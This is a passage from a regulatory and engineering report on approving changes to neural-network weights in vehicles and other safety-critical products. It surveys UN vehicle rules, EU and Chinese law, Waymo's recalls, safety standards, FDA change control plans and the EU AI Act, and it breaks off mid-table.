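| Whether entries in the approval documents need changing | Probably the software version, if they list it |
| Whether test results no longer cover the vehicle | Depends on how strictly the maker reads this |
| Whether it affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation | Emergency braking, if the edit has side effects |

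For an edited model, the entry on test results matters most. On a strict reading, the old results cover only the weights that were in the car during the tests, so they don't cover an edited model. On a looser reading, they still cover the car if it would pass the same tests again. The regulation does not specify which reading applies. The strict one would require the maker to return to the test track after changing a single weight, which few makers are likely to accept. Under the looser one, the maker could rerun the approval tests and do no further checks.

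Rerunning the approval tests would miss the most likely problem with the winter images. Early versions of UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking, set their pedestrian-braking requirements for ambient light of at least 2,000 lux, which means daylight. Dusk is much darker, so the edited detector could regularly miss people in dark coats at dusk and still pass every approval test.

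Other duties in Regulation 156 might cover this. The maker must consider any system the vehicle needs for safe operation, even if that system has no type approval. For every update, it must also record that the software has passed verification and validation. But the regulation requires only that the methods be "appropriate". It doesn't specify a number of test images, a list of conditions or a limit on negative flips.

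The records must also state the update's purpose, the systems and functions it may affect, which of these are type approved, and whether the maker sought approval for the update. After a crash, an authority could use these records to reconstruct the maker's reasoning. For this edit, the stated purpose would be to remove personal data, which would give an inspector no reason to look for missed pedestrians unless the maker had also recorded which side effects it tested for.

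The rules also require that if a wireless update fails or stops partway through installation, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement covers only faulty installation, so it doesn't address a model that installs correctly but performs worse than the one it replaced.

### One identification number may cover several sets of weights

Makers can use an RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) to show which approved software a vehicle carries. Each RXSWIN represents the software relevant to one regulation, with the regulation's number in place of the X. For example, driver assistance software under Regulation 171 has an R171SWIN.

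The maker has to change the RXSWIN only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker decides that the edited detector needs neither, the RXSWIN stays the same, and two cars that share it may be running different weights. An inspector must consult the maker's register to tell them apart. For every RXSWIN, the register lists the software versions before and after an update, along with data for checking each file's integrity.

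These data are typically hash values, short codes that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing even one weight in the model file will almost certainly change its hash. Comparing hashes can therefore show that two models differ, but not how differently they behave. A maker with a duty to erase personal data can delete the old model and still keep its hash in the register, as the regulation requires.

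Under the original regulation, makers could declare their software versions instead of using RXSWINs. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts these rules, has since approved a revised version, the 01 series of amendments, with 42 votes in favour and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page on a website that catalogues UN vehicle rules. According to an interpretation note summarised on the same page, the new series is stricter. When a maker updates vehicles that are already registered, it needs an RXSWIN for every type approval that it assesses in the process, except for systems that it does not plan to update.

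A related change brings road vehicles closer to aviation's idea of a baseline. When a vehicle is tested for approval, its maker must supply enough information, such as software versions and system parameters, to "uniquely identify the configuration" of all hardware and software that influence the result. This information goes into the test report. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025) gives the wording, which is part of a resolution that individual regulations can refer to. The World Forum adopted the change unanimously in November 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add similar clauses to 13 regulations, including those on emergency braking and driver assistance.

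The new wording does not mention weights, but a detector's weights affect its performance. Including the hash of the compiled model in the test report would tie the results to one exact set of weights. A version name would do this only if the maker changed it after every edit.

Documents that GlobalAutoRegs lists for 2026 show that officials are still working out how to number the approval extensions that software updates cause. In the same documents, Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the maker's update processes and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems for assessment and enforcement. Germany proposed that the same authority do both, but the UK replied that this would have huge consequences for makers that deal with several authorities. Germany's concern applies strongly to edited models, because the authority that approved the braking system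 may never have examined the process the maker uses to conclude that an edit leaves braking unaffected.

### Revision, extension or new approval

Regulation 156 covers the update process, while each driving function is approved under its own regulation. One such regulation is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the World Forum. It covers systems that steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible, and it shows how an authority amends an approval.

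The maker must notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle type. A type is defined by essential aspects, which include the "system characteristics and design" of the driver-assistance system. A maker could argue that editing a few weights changes neither the characteristics nor the design, and it makes this judgement before the authority knows about the edit.

Once notified of a change, the authority can treat it as a revision if the recorded details have changed but appreciable adverse effects are unlikely. It then only has to reissue the relevant pages. The change is an extension if it requires further inspections or tests, if information on the official approval form has changed, or if the maker wants approval under a later version of the regulation. After consulting the maker, the authority can also decide that the vehicle needs a new type approval.

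The rules for the software number, R171SWIN, are circular. The number appears on the approval form, so changing it requires an extension. But under Regulation 156, the maker changes the number only if the update leads to an extension or a new approval. Neither rule sets how much a model may change before the process has to begin. In practice, the decision depends on whether adverse effects are likely. This resembles the test for a minor change in aviation, and the maker supplies most of the evidence.

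In the Netherlands, for example, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies heavily on neural networks, in April 2026. Tesla had applied under UN Regulation 171 and, for features that the UN rules did not yet allow, under Article 39 of the EU's framework regulation on type approval. Article 39 lets an authority make an exception for new technology if test results show that it is at least as safe as the rules require.

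The approval covers the system that RDW examined, but Tesla regularly releases new versions with retrained networks. Under the framework regulation, Tesla must tell RDW without delay about any change to the details recorded in its approval documents. RDW then decides whether the change requires a revision, an extension or a new approval. How often Tesla must return to RDW depends largely on how precisely the documents describe the networks. If they record only general functions, many retrained versions could fit the same description. A version that changed one of the excepted features would raise a further problem, because the exception relies on test results for the earlier behaviour.

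After release, Regulation 171 also requires the maker to notify the authority as soon as practical of any crash it learns of that happened while the system was on, or within five seconds of its being switched on, and that caused an injury needing medical help or set off the airbags. At least once a year, the maker must report the number of such crashes and the distance driven. If the system changed significantly during the year, the report must separate the figures to reflect the change.

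A made-up example shows why this separation matters. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million kilometres in a year and has six serious crashes, or one per 50 million kilometres. The maker edited the model after 200 million kilometres. Two crashes happened before the edit and four in the 100 million kilometres after it, so the crash rate quadrupled. Even with the figures separated, this is weak evidence that the edit made the model less safe. If the edit had made no difference, at least four of the six crashes would still fall in the last third of the distance about 10% of the time. A maker that considered its edit insignificant would not have to separate the figures.

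### Rules for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving systems that drive without human supervision. It relies on Regulation 156 for updates and requires the maker to keep the system safe and compliant throughout its life, as sensors wear out and new traffic scenarios appear. A model that was adequate at approval may therefore need editing later.

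When such a vehicle records a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or another event, the record must identify the software present by either its identification number or its software versions. If an edit did not lead to an extension, investigators with only the identification number could not tell whether the vehicle was using the old or the new weights.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the clauses on software updates unchanged. It added technical requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. The aim is to let makers sell such cars in unlimited numbers, whereas the EU had capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type each year.

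The amendment adds a requirement that the operating manual for a valet-parking system include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain, which might include a new ramp or different lighting in a car park. There is no equivalent requirement for planned changes to the model, although they can have the same effect. For example, a car becomes less able to detect people if the car park gets darker or if the car's detector gets worse in dim light.

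The most recent international rules are in UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, which the World Forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) indicate that it relies less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the maker's safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

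In principle, this approach suits edited models better than a fixed test does. A daylight braking test can't reveal a weakness at dusk, but in a safety case the maker has to argue that the system copes with all the conditions in its operational design domain, and has to repair that argument if an edit weakens part of it. It is hard to decide which edits do so. A list of future work from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds". The officials who wrote the regulation thus recognised that makers and authorities need to know when an update is large enough to matter, but left the question for later. The group that will continue their work holds its first meeting from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

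Sources differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to do so about a month after adoption. But on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) was still circulating the text to the countries concerned, which will be bound only if they do not object or opt out. The treaty behind the regulation gives them six months to object, so the earliest date would be the end of January 2027. The one-month estimate may refer to the parallel global technical regulation, which the World Forum adopted at the same session under a different treaty.

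### Recalls in the United States

The United States takes part only in that second treaty. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country then decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of a global technical regulation. A country that finds it can't do so must explain why in writing.

For now, self-certification also applies to updates. A US maker can edit a detector's weights, test the result as it sees fit and install it on every car the same night. If the maker finds a safety defect, it must report the defect to the agency within five working days and correct it for free. Lawyers call this a recall, even though the correction may reach the owner as a download.

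Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, has recalled its software several times. In May 2025, it recalled 1,212 vehicles because earlier software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had finished installing the corrected software across its fleet in December 2024, nearly five months before the public learned of the defect and the correction through the recall. Under a system of prior approval, an authority might have examined the new software before Waymo installed it.

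The next recall, in December 2025, shows the weakness of this arrangement. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, where the law requires drivers to wait while children get on and off. Waymo updated the software in November and then recalled about 3,000 vehicles, but the local school district kept recording violations. The update had presumably met Waymo's own release criteria, but the first independent check came from cameras on the buses.

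In May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles that might slow down but keep driving into floodwater on higher-speed roads. It had no permanent fix yet, so it limited where and when the cars could operate in bad weather. When a model is faulty, narrowing the operational design domain in this way can be safer than a hurried edit because it leaves the weights and the evidence about them unchanged.

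### Filing and approval in China

In China, under rules the industry ministry introduced in 2022, a maker must file each update with the ministry. If the update does not affect safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the maker can go ahead. Otherwise, the maker must also submit evidence that the vehicle still meets the rules. It must amend the product's market approval beforehand if any registered technical parameters change. Updates to automated driving at level 3 or above, where the driver may stop watching the road, need the ministry's approval.

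In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened control with a joint notice that forbids makers from releasing an update without filing it and from using updates to hide defects and avoid responsibility for them. A mandatory national standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect in January 2026. Its requirements resemble those of Regulation 156.

Sorting updates by effect is sensible, but for an edited model it puts the classification before the testing needed to justify it. The maker of the pedestrian detector intends no effect on safety, which points to the lightest category. That category requires the least evidence of testing, yet only thorough testing can show whether the edit really has no effect on safety. A cautious authority would put any edit to a safety-related model in the second category, whatever its purpose.

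### What engineering standards add

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems in many industries, has a graded list of what to do after a change, which the laws above lack. The list is the modification table in Part 3, which covers software. The grades depend on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 and rises with the amount of risk reduction the system must provide. The table below gives the grades from the 2010 edition, where R means recommended and HR means highly recommended.

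| Measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Reverify the changed module | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Reverify affected modules | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Revalidate the complete system | – | R | HR | HR |
| Regression validation | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Configuration management | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Data recording and analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
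| Trace requirements forward to the modification plan | R | R | HR | HR |
| Trace the modification plan back to requirements | R | R | HR | HR |

After a software change, a maker can either revalidate the complete system or use regression validation, which repeats earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything that used to work. A maker that chooses regression validation should justify the choice.

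The grades depend on how much harm a failure could do, not on the size of the change. Someone who alters one line of SIL 4 software faces the same list as someone who rewrites a whole module. This principle is sound for weight edits, but the list is hard to apply to them. Engineers using it must be able to tell changed modules from affected ones, and a neural network may amount to one large module, in which case every edit means reverifying the entire network. The standard was also not written with learned models in mind. Elsewhere in the same part, it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

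Car makers mostly work to ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. Its change management clause, in Part 8, requires a formal request that describes the change exactly, gives the reason for it and names the configuration it applies to. Engineers then analyse which work products the change affects, who needs to be involved and how it could affect safety. Authorised people accept, reject or postpone the request based on this analysis. If they accept it, engineers make the change, repeat the verification and update the documents. Part 6 has separate requirements for calibration data, the adjustable numbers that tune a vehicle's software.

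Under this procedure, someone other than the engineer who edited the detector would decide whether to release it. The procedure might not uncover the problem at dusk, however. When a detector fails to recognise a person in a dark coat, the cause is usually insufficient ability rather than a malfunction in its hardware or calculations.

ISO 21448 is the standard for this kind of hazard. Its 2022 edition includes a clause on the operation phase, in which the maker monitors cars already on the road for signs of unexpected risk, evaluates what it finds and decides how to respond. These signs include newly discovered conditions in which the system performs badly and changes in how people use the roads. If monitoring reveals that a model needs an edit, the maker has to reassess the model's insufficiencies afterward, because the earlier conclusions concerned the old weights.

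ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, builds on both of these standards. Its clause 14 covers measures during operation, including repeated evaluation of the argument that the AI system is safe. This clause fits edited models more closely than the older standards do, since it treats the safety argument as one that can lapse while the car is in use. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues when a need is urgent and agreement on a full standard is not yet close.

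UL 4600, a US standard for judging the safety of autonomous products, puts the most emphasis on the safety case. The maker must keep the case up to date throughout the product's life and examine how each change affects it. The maker must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, linked to particular claims. For example, a maker might claim that its detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters at dusk. If the measured rate after an edit is one in 4,000, the claim is false, and the maker must correct either the model or the argument.

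Unlearning can weaken a safety-case claim that relied on the training data, as with the runway detector approved partly for its images of dusk, even if the edited model gives the same answer on every test image. Under UL 4600, the maker would have to rewrite that part of the argument, and it could do so only if somebody had recorded that the deleted images were part of the evidence.

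## Can a model change be approved before it is made?

Under the FAA's old order, a new autopilot gain could count as a minor change if it lay within a band the agency had already approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to AI models in medical devices. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application.

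In 2019, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance, and Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged, which doesn't suit AI. Car and aircraft approvals are based on much the same expectation. UN Regulation 156 is the closest to the FDA's approach. Under it, an authority certifies a car maker's update process, but this doesn't approve any particular future change.

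### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which explains them in detail.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. Typical changes are retraining on more data of the same kind, supporting another model of scanner, and improving performance for one group of patients within the approved population. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether all devices will receive the same changes. Every change must keep the device within its intended use and should be meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness.

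The modification protocol sets out how the maker will handle data, retrain and evaluate the model, and release the update. It fixes the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance limits before the modified model exists, and keeps the test data away from the developers. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent previous version. If a change fails its tests, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

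The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The maker compares the unmodified device to a version with only one change, doing this for each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The maker also has to consider the rest of the device, including any hardware the model controls.

### Changes that need a new submission

A change can fall outside a plan because the plan does not mention it or because the maker did not follow the protocol. The FDA illustrates both cases with hypothetical devices.

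One example is a bedside monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor's sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. After retraining, the maker finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't claim this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions.

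The other device recommends ventilator settings. Its maker retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer). This change also needs a new submission, even though the plan described the retraining. By the same logic, a car maker that promised to have people label its test images would need new approval to switch to automatic labels halfway through. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too.

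### How device makers have used these plans

Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. Of the 794 that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had one, according to research that Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers could not say what had deterred manufacturers. Use may be growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, and the FDA had cleared 22 of them in 2025. The devices' public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or thresholds for retraining, though the confidential plans may.

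One maker, IMVARIA, has published its limits for changing a model. Its Fibresolve model reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 together with a plan for changing it. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 when these data are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

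| Measure | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease that it identifies | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity: share of other patients that it correctly rules out | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan also required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2 met this requirement because the lower ends of both intervals are far above −10.

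The results also include negative flips. The versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, so they disagreed on ten. Version 2 was right about six more patients than version 1, so it corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. None of the published limits rules out such new errors as long as the averages remain acceptable.

These limits may suit a tool that supplements a doctor's judgement, but they would be far too loose for automatic braking. A detector that finds 99.5% of pedestrians misses 5 in 1,000. If its detection rate fell by 10 percentage points, it would miss 105 in 1,000, or 21 times as many.

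### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also treats planned changes differently from unplanned ones. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, it must be checked against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

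A planned change therefore doesn't meet the definition in Article 3(23). Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A detector with frozen weights doesn't continue to learn in the usual sense, so its maker would probably have to rely on the definition instead.

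An unplanned edit is substantial only if it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Since the requirements include accuracy and robustness, the maker has to test the edited model to find out whether the edit is substantial. For planned changes, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A sentence such as "we may remove training data on request" might satisfy one assessor and not another.

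For cars and aircraft, neither article applies directly. The laws on vehicle type approval and aviation safety are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products they cover. When the European Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components under those laws, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section covers technical documentation, which must describe any predetermined changes, but it does not include Article 43. A future rule for cars could therefore require makers to describe planned edits without exempting those edits from approval.

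The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so they now start in August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* shows that seven articles of the aviation safety regulation now have a paragraph requiring the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account. The EU described this as a technical correction that does not change aviation's own approval procedures. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, but it did not amend the law on vehicle type approval.

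### Which edits could a plan cover?

The FDA's guidance is mostly about retraining, but a direct weight edit could fit its framework. The agency asks makers which parts of the model they will modify, such as "only a certain set of coefficients," and whether the modification requires retraining. Whether an edit suits a plan depends on how much of the edit and its tests the maker can specify in advance.

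Routine deletion requests are good candidates for advance approval, because a maker that films public roads can expect them. The maker can choose the unlearning method, the layers to edit and the tests before any request arrives. It can't know which images people will want removed, so the plan has to limit the size and composition of the forget set. Thirty images of one passer-by would probably fall within those limits. Removing the 2,000 winter images would probably still require ordinary approval, because so many of them show people in dark coats at dusk.

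Some corrections are also predictable. New types of electric scooter appear every year, and a detector's maker could plan to fine-tune it on pictures of their riders. If the detector is already meant to find riders of such vehicles, this resembles the retraining on new data that the FDA accepts.

A steering edit made in response to an unforeseen failure is much harder to plan. Suppose crash reports show that the detector misses people under large umbrellas, and engineers add a steering vector to one layer in response. At the time of approval, nobody knew that umbrellas were a problem, which layer to change or how strongly to steer. The original test set may also contain too few umbrellas to show whether the edit worked.

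The maker could try to write a broader plan that allows any steering vector up to a certain length, but even a short vector can change many decisions near the detection threshold. Such a plan would also lack the specific modifications the FDA expects. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of plans for AI medical devices, which is that they cover only changes the maker can anticipate when it applies.

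### An outline plan for the pedestrian detector

The table sketches a plan for handling deletion requests, based on the FDA's three parts. The numbers are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

| Part | Item | What the plan would specify |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Purpose | Removing the influence of training images after a valid erasure request, with no new functions and no change to the operational design domain |
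| | Size of each edit | At most 200 images, and at most 1% of the training images for any listed condition, such as dusk, rain or wheelchair users |
| | Total | At most five edits or 500 images before the maker retrains the model and applies for a new approval |
| Protocol | Method | One unlearning method, with its settings and the layers it may change |
| | Test data | Recordings that the developers have never seen, with enough examples of every listed condition |
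| | Check on forgetting | A fixed test of whether the images' influence is gone, with a pass mark |
| | Check on safety | Limits on missed pedestrians, false alarms and errors in confidence, both overall and for each condition |
| | Negative flips | A maximum number, and a review of each one by engineers who did not make the edit |
| | Version tested | The compiled model on the car's own computer, followed by braking tests |
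| | Comparison | Both the originally approved model and the latest version |
| | Failure | No release, a record of the failure and a report to the authority |
| | Release | A few cars first, with a measured level of missed detections or false braking that stops the rollout |
| | Fallback | A restricted operating mode, in case the law forbids restoring the old weights |
| Impact assessment | Interactions | Effects on other functions that share the network, and the combined effect of the maximum number of edits |

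The comparison with the originally approved model is essential. Suppose this model misses 20 of 10,000 pedestrians at dusk, and each edit is allowed to increase misses by up to a quarter. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, the limit rises from 25 misses after the first edit to about 61 after the fifth. If it compares every version with the original, the limit stays at 25.

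The cap on the total number of edits is also necessary, because damage from repeated edits can grow suddenly after several rounds that looked acceptable. A maker could give the authority advance evidence of how its method behaves by running five trial deletions on a copy of the detector and submitting the results with the plan, though the trial forget sets might be easier than the real ones.

### Arguments for and against advance approval

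Plans could get corrections to users sooner. Freyer and colleagues say that the paperwork and cost of reassessment often lead medical device makers to keep their AI models unchanged after sale. That can leave known weaknesses in use. A plan would also make it easier for the car maker to answer an erasure request within CNIL's deadline.

With a plan, the maker also has to choose its tests before it sees the results. Without one, engineers who have just edited a detector can pick the metric or test images that make it look best, perhaps without meaning to. A plan makes this harder, provided that the test data stay secret. But each round of testing reveals a little about the data, and a maker that keeps adjusting its edits until one passes may end up with a model that does well mainly on that test set. The FDA therefore asks makers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data.

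The main objection is that the plan's tests cover only the side effects its writers thought of. If nobody listed people under umbrellas as a condition, an edit could make the detector worse at finding them and still meet every limit. An assessor might notice this in the finished model, but under a plan no assessor has to examine it before release. When a maker later submits the device for another reason, the FDA wants a summary of the changes made under the plan but does not intend to review their adequacy again. A mistake in the plan could therefore affect every edit made under it, which makes monitoring on the road more important.

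Advance approval also helps least with the most urgent corrections. Makers can plan for erasure requests and new scooters, but dangerous faults are often unforeseen, so correcting them would need a new approval. Until that approval is granted, the maker could restrict where and when the system operates, as Waymo did after its floodwater recall. A plan could authorise such restrictions in advance.

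## Does change-impact analysis work when the changed item is a set of weights?

If no approved plan covers an edit, the maker has to analyse its impact and decide which evidence to renew. For the autopilot gain, this analysis narrowed the work to one requirement and its tests. For an edited network, the analysis can still show that the program code, the timing and some neighbouring functions are unaffected, but it usually can't show which of the network's decisions are unaffected.

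### What the analysis takes for granted

A change-impact analysis saves work only if engineers can trace each requirement to the parts of the software that fulfil it. The change must also stay within known boundaries, and the existing evidence for the parts it doesn't affect must remain valid.

Engineers have well-tried techniques for checking these assumptions in conventional software. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a presentation from the certification firm exida, lists techniques that do not carry over directly to typical AI models, including tracing requirements to the implementation, measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, and testing units, modules and internal interfaces separately. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, explain that code coverage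 is a problem because a network's program flow is so simple that a single random input can exercise all the code, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights.

The table below shows whether each assumption holds for the three kinds of edit. Its entries are inferences from how the editing methods work and do not come from any standard.

| Assumption | Unlearning | Steering edit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
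| Engineers can trace requirements to parts | No. The forget set is a list of images, and no requirement corresponds to it | Partly. The direction stands for a concept such as "dark coat", but the edited layer serves other requirements too | Partly. The edit traces to a list of wrong outputs, but the same weights help to produce correct ones |
| The change stays within known boundaries | Not if the method alters all the weights. With SISA, only the models for some shards change, but every decision depends on their votes | The stored change stays in the chosen layers, but its effect passes to all later layers | The stored change may be a single matrix, but a rank-one edit shifts that layer's output for nearly all inputs |
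| Unaffected parts keep their evidence | Only parts outside the network, if all the weights change | Layers before the edit, and functions that use only those layers | Layers before the edit, and functions that use only those layers |

Evidence about the layers before an edit is the easiest to keep. If engineers edit layer 30 of a 40-layer network that passes information only forwards, layers 1 to 29 produce exactly the same outputs as before for any given image, but the outputs of layer 30 and all later layers may change.

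Even this guarantee covers only one image at a time. A detector that tracks people from frame to frame reuses some of its outputs as inputs. If an edit makes a car brake later, its camera also records a different scene a second afterward. In both cases, a change in a late layer changes the input that the early layers receive next.

### Are weights code or data?

Under DO-178C, a supplier can manage parameter data items, such as configuration tables, separately from the program. If weights qualify as parameter data items, the supplier can replace them without verifying the program again.

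FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), an aid for the agency's own engineers, explains that separate verification is possible only if the supplier meets every condition in section 6.6 of the standard. In plain terms, the conditions are as follows:

- Tests have shown that the program correctly handles any file with the permitted structure and values.
- The program copes safely with files that break those rules.
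- Engineers can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.
- The supplier's documents allow it to manage the file separately.

*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the standard, links the first two conditions to limits that the supplier sets in its requirements. The autopilot gain easily meets all four conditions because the supplier can test the program across the full range of permitted gains.

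Valot, Mechouche and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA apply this approach to a neural network in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). The network estimates a helicopter's takeoff weight from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, because no onboard sensor can measure it. They assume software level C and store the network's parameters as a parameter data item, so that retraining doesn't change the documents for the code.

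This works only if the program is safe for any parameters it might receive. Clamps replace some of the network's usual functions and cut values off at 0 and 1. The 1-norm of each weight matrix must also stay below its value before training. The last step is to calculate the range of each layer's output and confirm that the computer's number format can hold it.

The size limit prevents arithmetic overflow, but it doesn't protect accuracy. Multiplying every weight by −1 would leave each matrix's 1-norm (its largest column sum of absolute values) unchanged but make the estimates worthless. Damping can't push a matrix over the limit because it only shrinks weights, but a rank-one edit can. In the earlier two-by-two example, the edit doubled the matrix's 1-norm from 1 to 2.

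Dmitriev and colleagues reject the whole approach. They argue that verifying all the behaviour the file produces is practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network that nobody can interpret. Valot and colleagues cite the conditions on robustness and separate management, but not the condition on behaviour.

The disagreement seems to depend on what counts as verifying behaviour, although neither paper puts it this way. One of the helicopter network's statistical requirements is a mean error below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. Engineers can verify this with a test set, and the measured error was 1.9%, but they could not account for every possible output. A pedestrian detector also has to be verified statistically, but an acceptable average could hide repeated failures at dusk.

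The standard also has two objectives for the parameter file itself. *FTP1034* (2022), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, quotes both in full. The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are not official guidance. One objective requires the supplier to show that each element in the file has the correct value. A gain of 0.9 is correct because a requirement specifies it, but no requirement specifies that a particular weight should be 0.0137. For a weight, engineers can check only that the file contains the number training or editing produced.

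The other objective, which applies at levels A to C, requires verification to cover every element. This is probably too easy to meet for a network, since processing a single image uses most of the weights. The supplier could formally satisfy it with very few tests.

Even if weights are parameter data, editing them may require a new approval. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) distinguishes files by when the supplier fills them in. If the supplier fills in a file before certification, any later change to its contents requires an impact analysis, reverification and recertification. Other files are filled in at the factory. For example, an engine controller may need a table of corrections for its own pressure sensor. The authority approves the table's structure, its permitted range and the process for filling it in.

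A detector's weights resemble the first kind of file, because the approval tests depended on their values. A technician can check the engine table by comparing the sensor's corrected reading with a known pressure, but nobody can measure what a single weight should be.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 has a similar category called calibration data, such as an engine's idle speed. Part 6 of the standard (ISO, 2018) requires the maker to specify the data's valid values, purpose and known interdependencies, and to use checks that detect unintended changes to safety-related values. The data inherit the highest safety level of any requirement they could violate.

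Weights can formally meet most of these conditions. A maker can state a range for them and protect the file with an error-detecting code. The condition on interdependencies is harder to apply because almost every weight's effect depends on many other weights. The standard covers only *known* interdependencies, so a maker might list none and still comply.

The maker must also verify that the software provides its specified safety functions with the released calibration data in place, which closes most of this gap. After editing a pedestrian detector's weights, the maker would therefore have to verify again that it detects pedestrians.

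Classifying weights as data thus preserves evidence about the program under both standards, but preserves little evidence about the model's behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues' own solution preserves even less, because it treats the trained network as part of the detailed requirements from which engineers write the code. An edit would then change the requirements. Their argument covers level D, where the objectives for detailed requirements do not apply, so it can't simply be extended to emergency braking.

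### Editing one head of a shared network

If engineers can't tell which decisions an edit affects, they can design the system so that fewer decisions are at risk. When several driving tasks share a network's early layers, each task also has its own later layers, called a head. Suppose the pedestrian detector is one head, and two others find lanes and read signs. The engineers freeze the shared layers and edit only the pedestrian head.

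The table gives the likely consequences for the original evidence. These are inferences from the design, not rulings by an authority.

| Original evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
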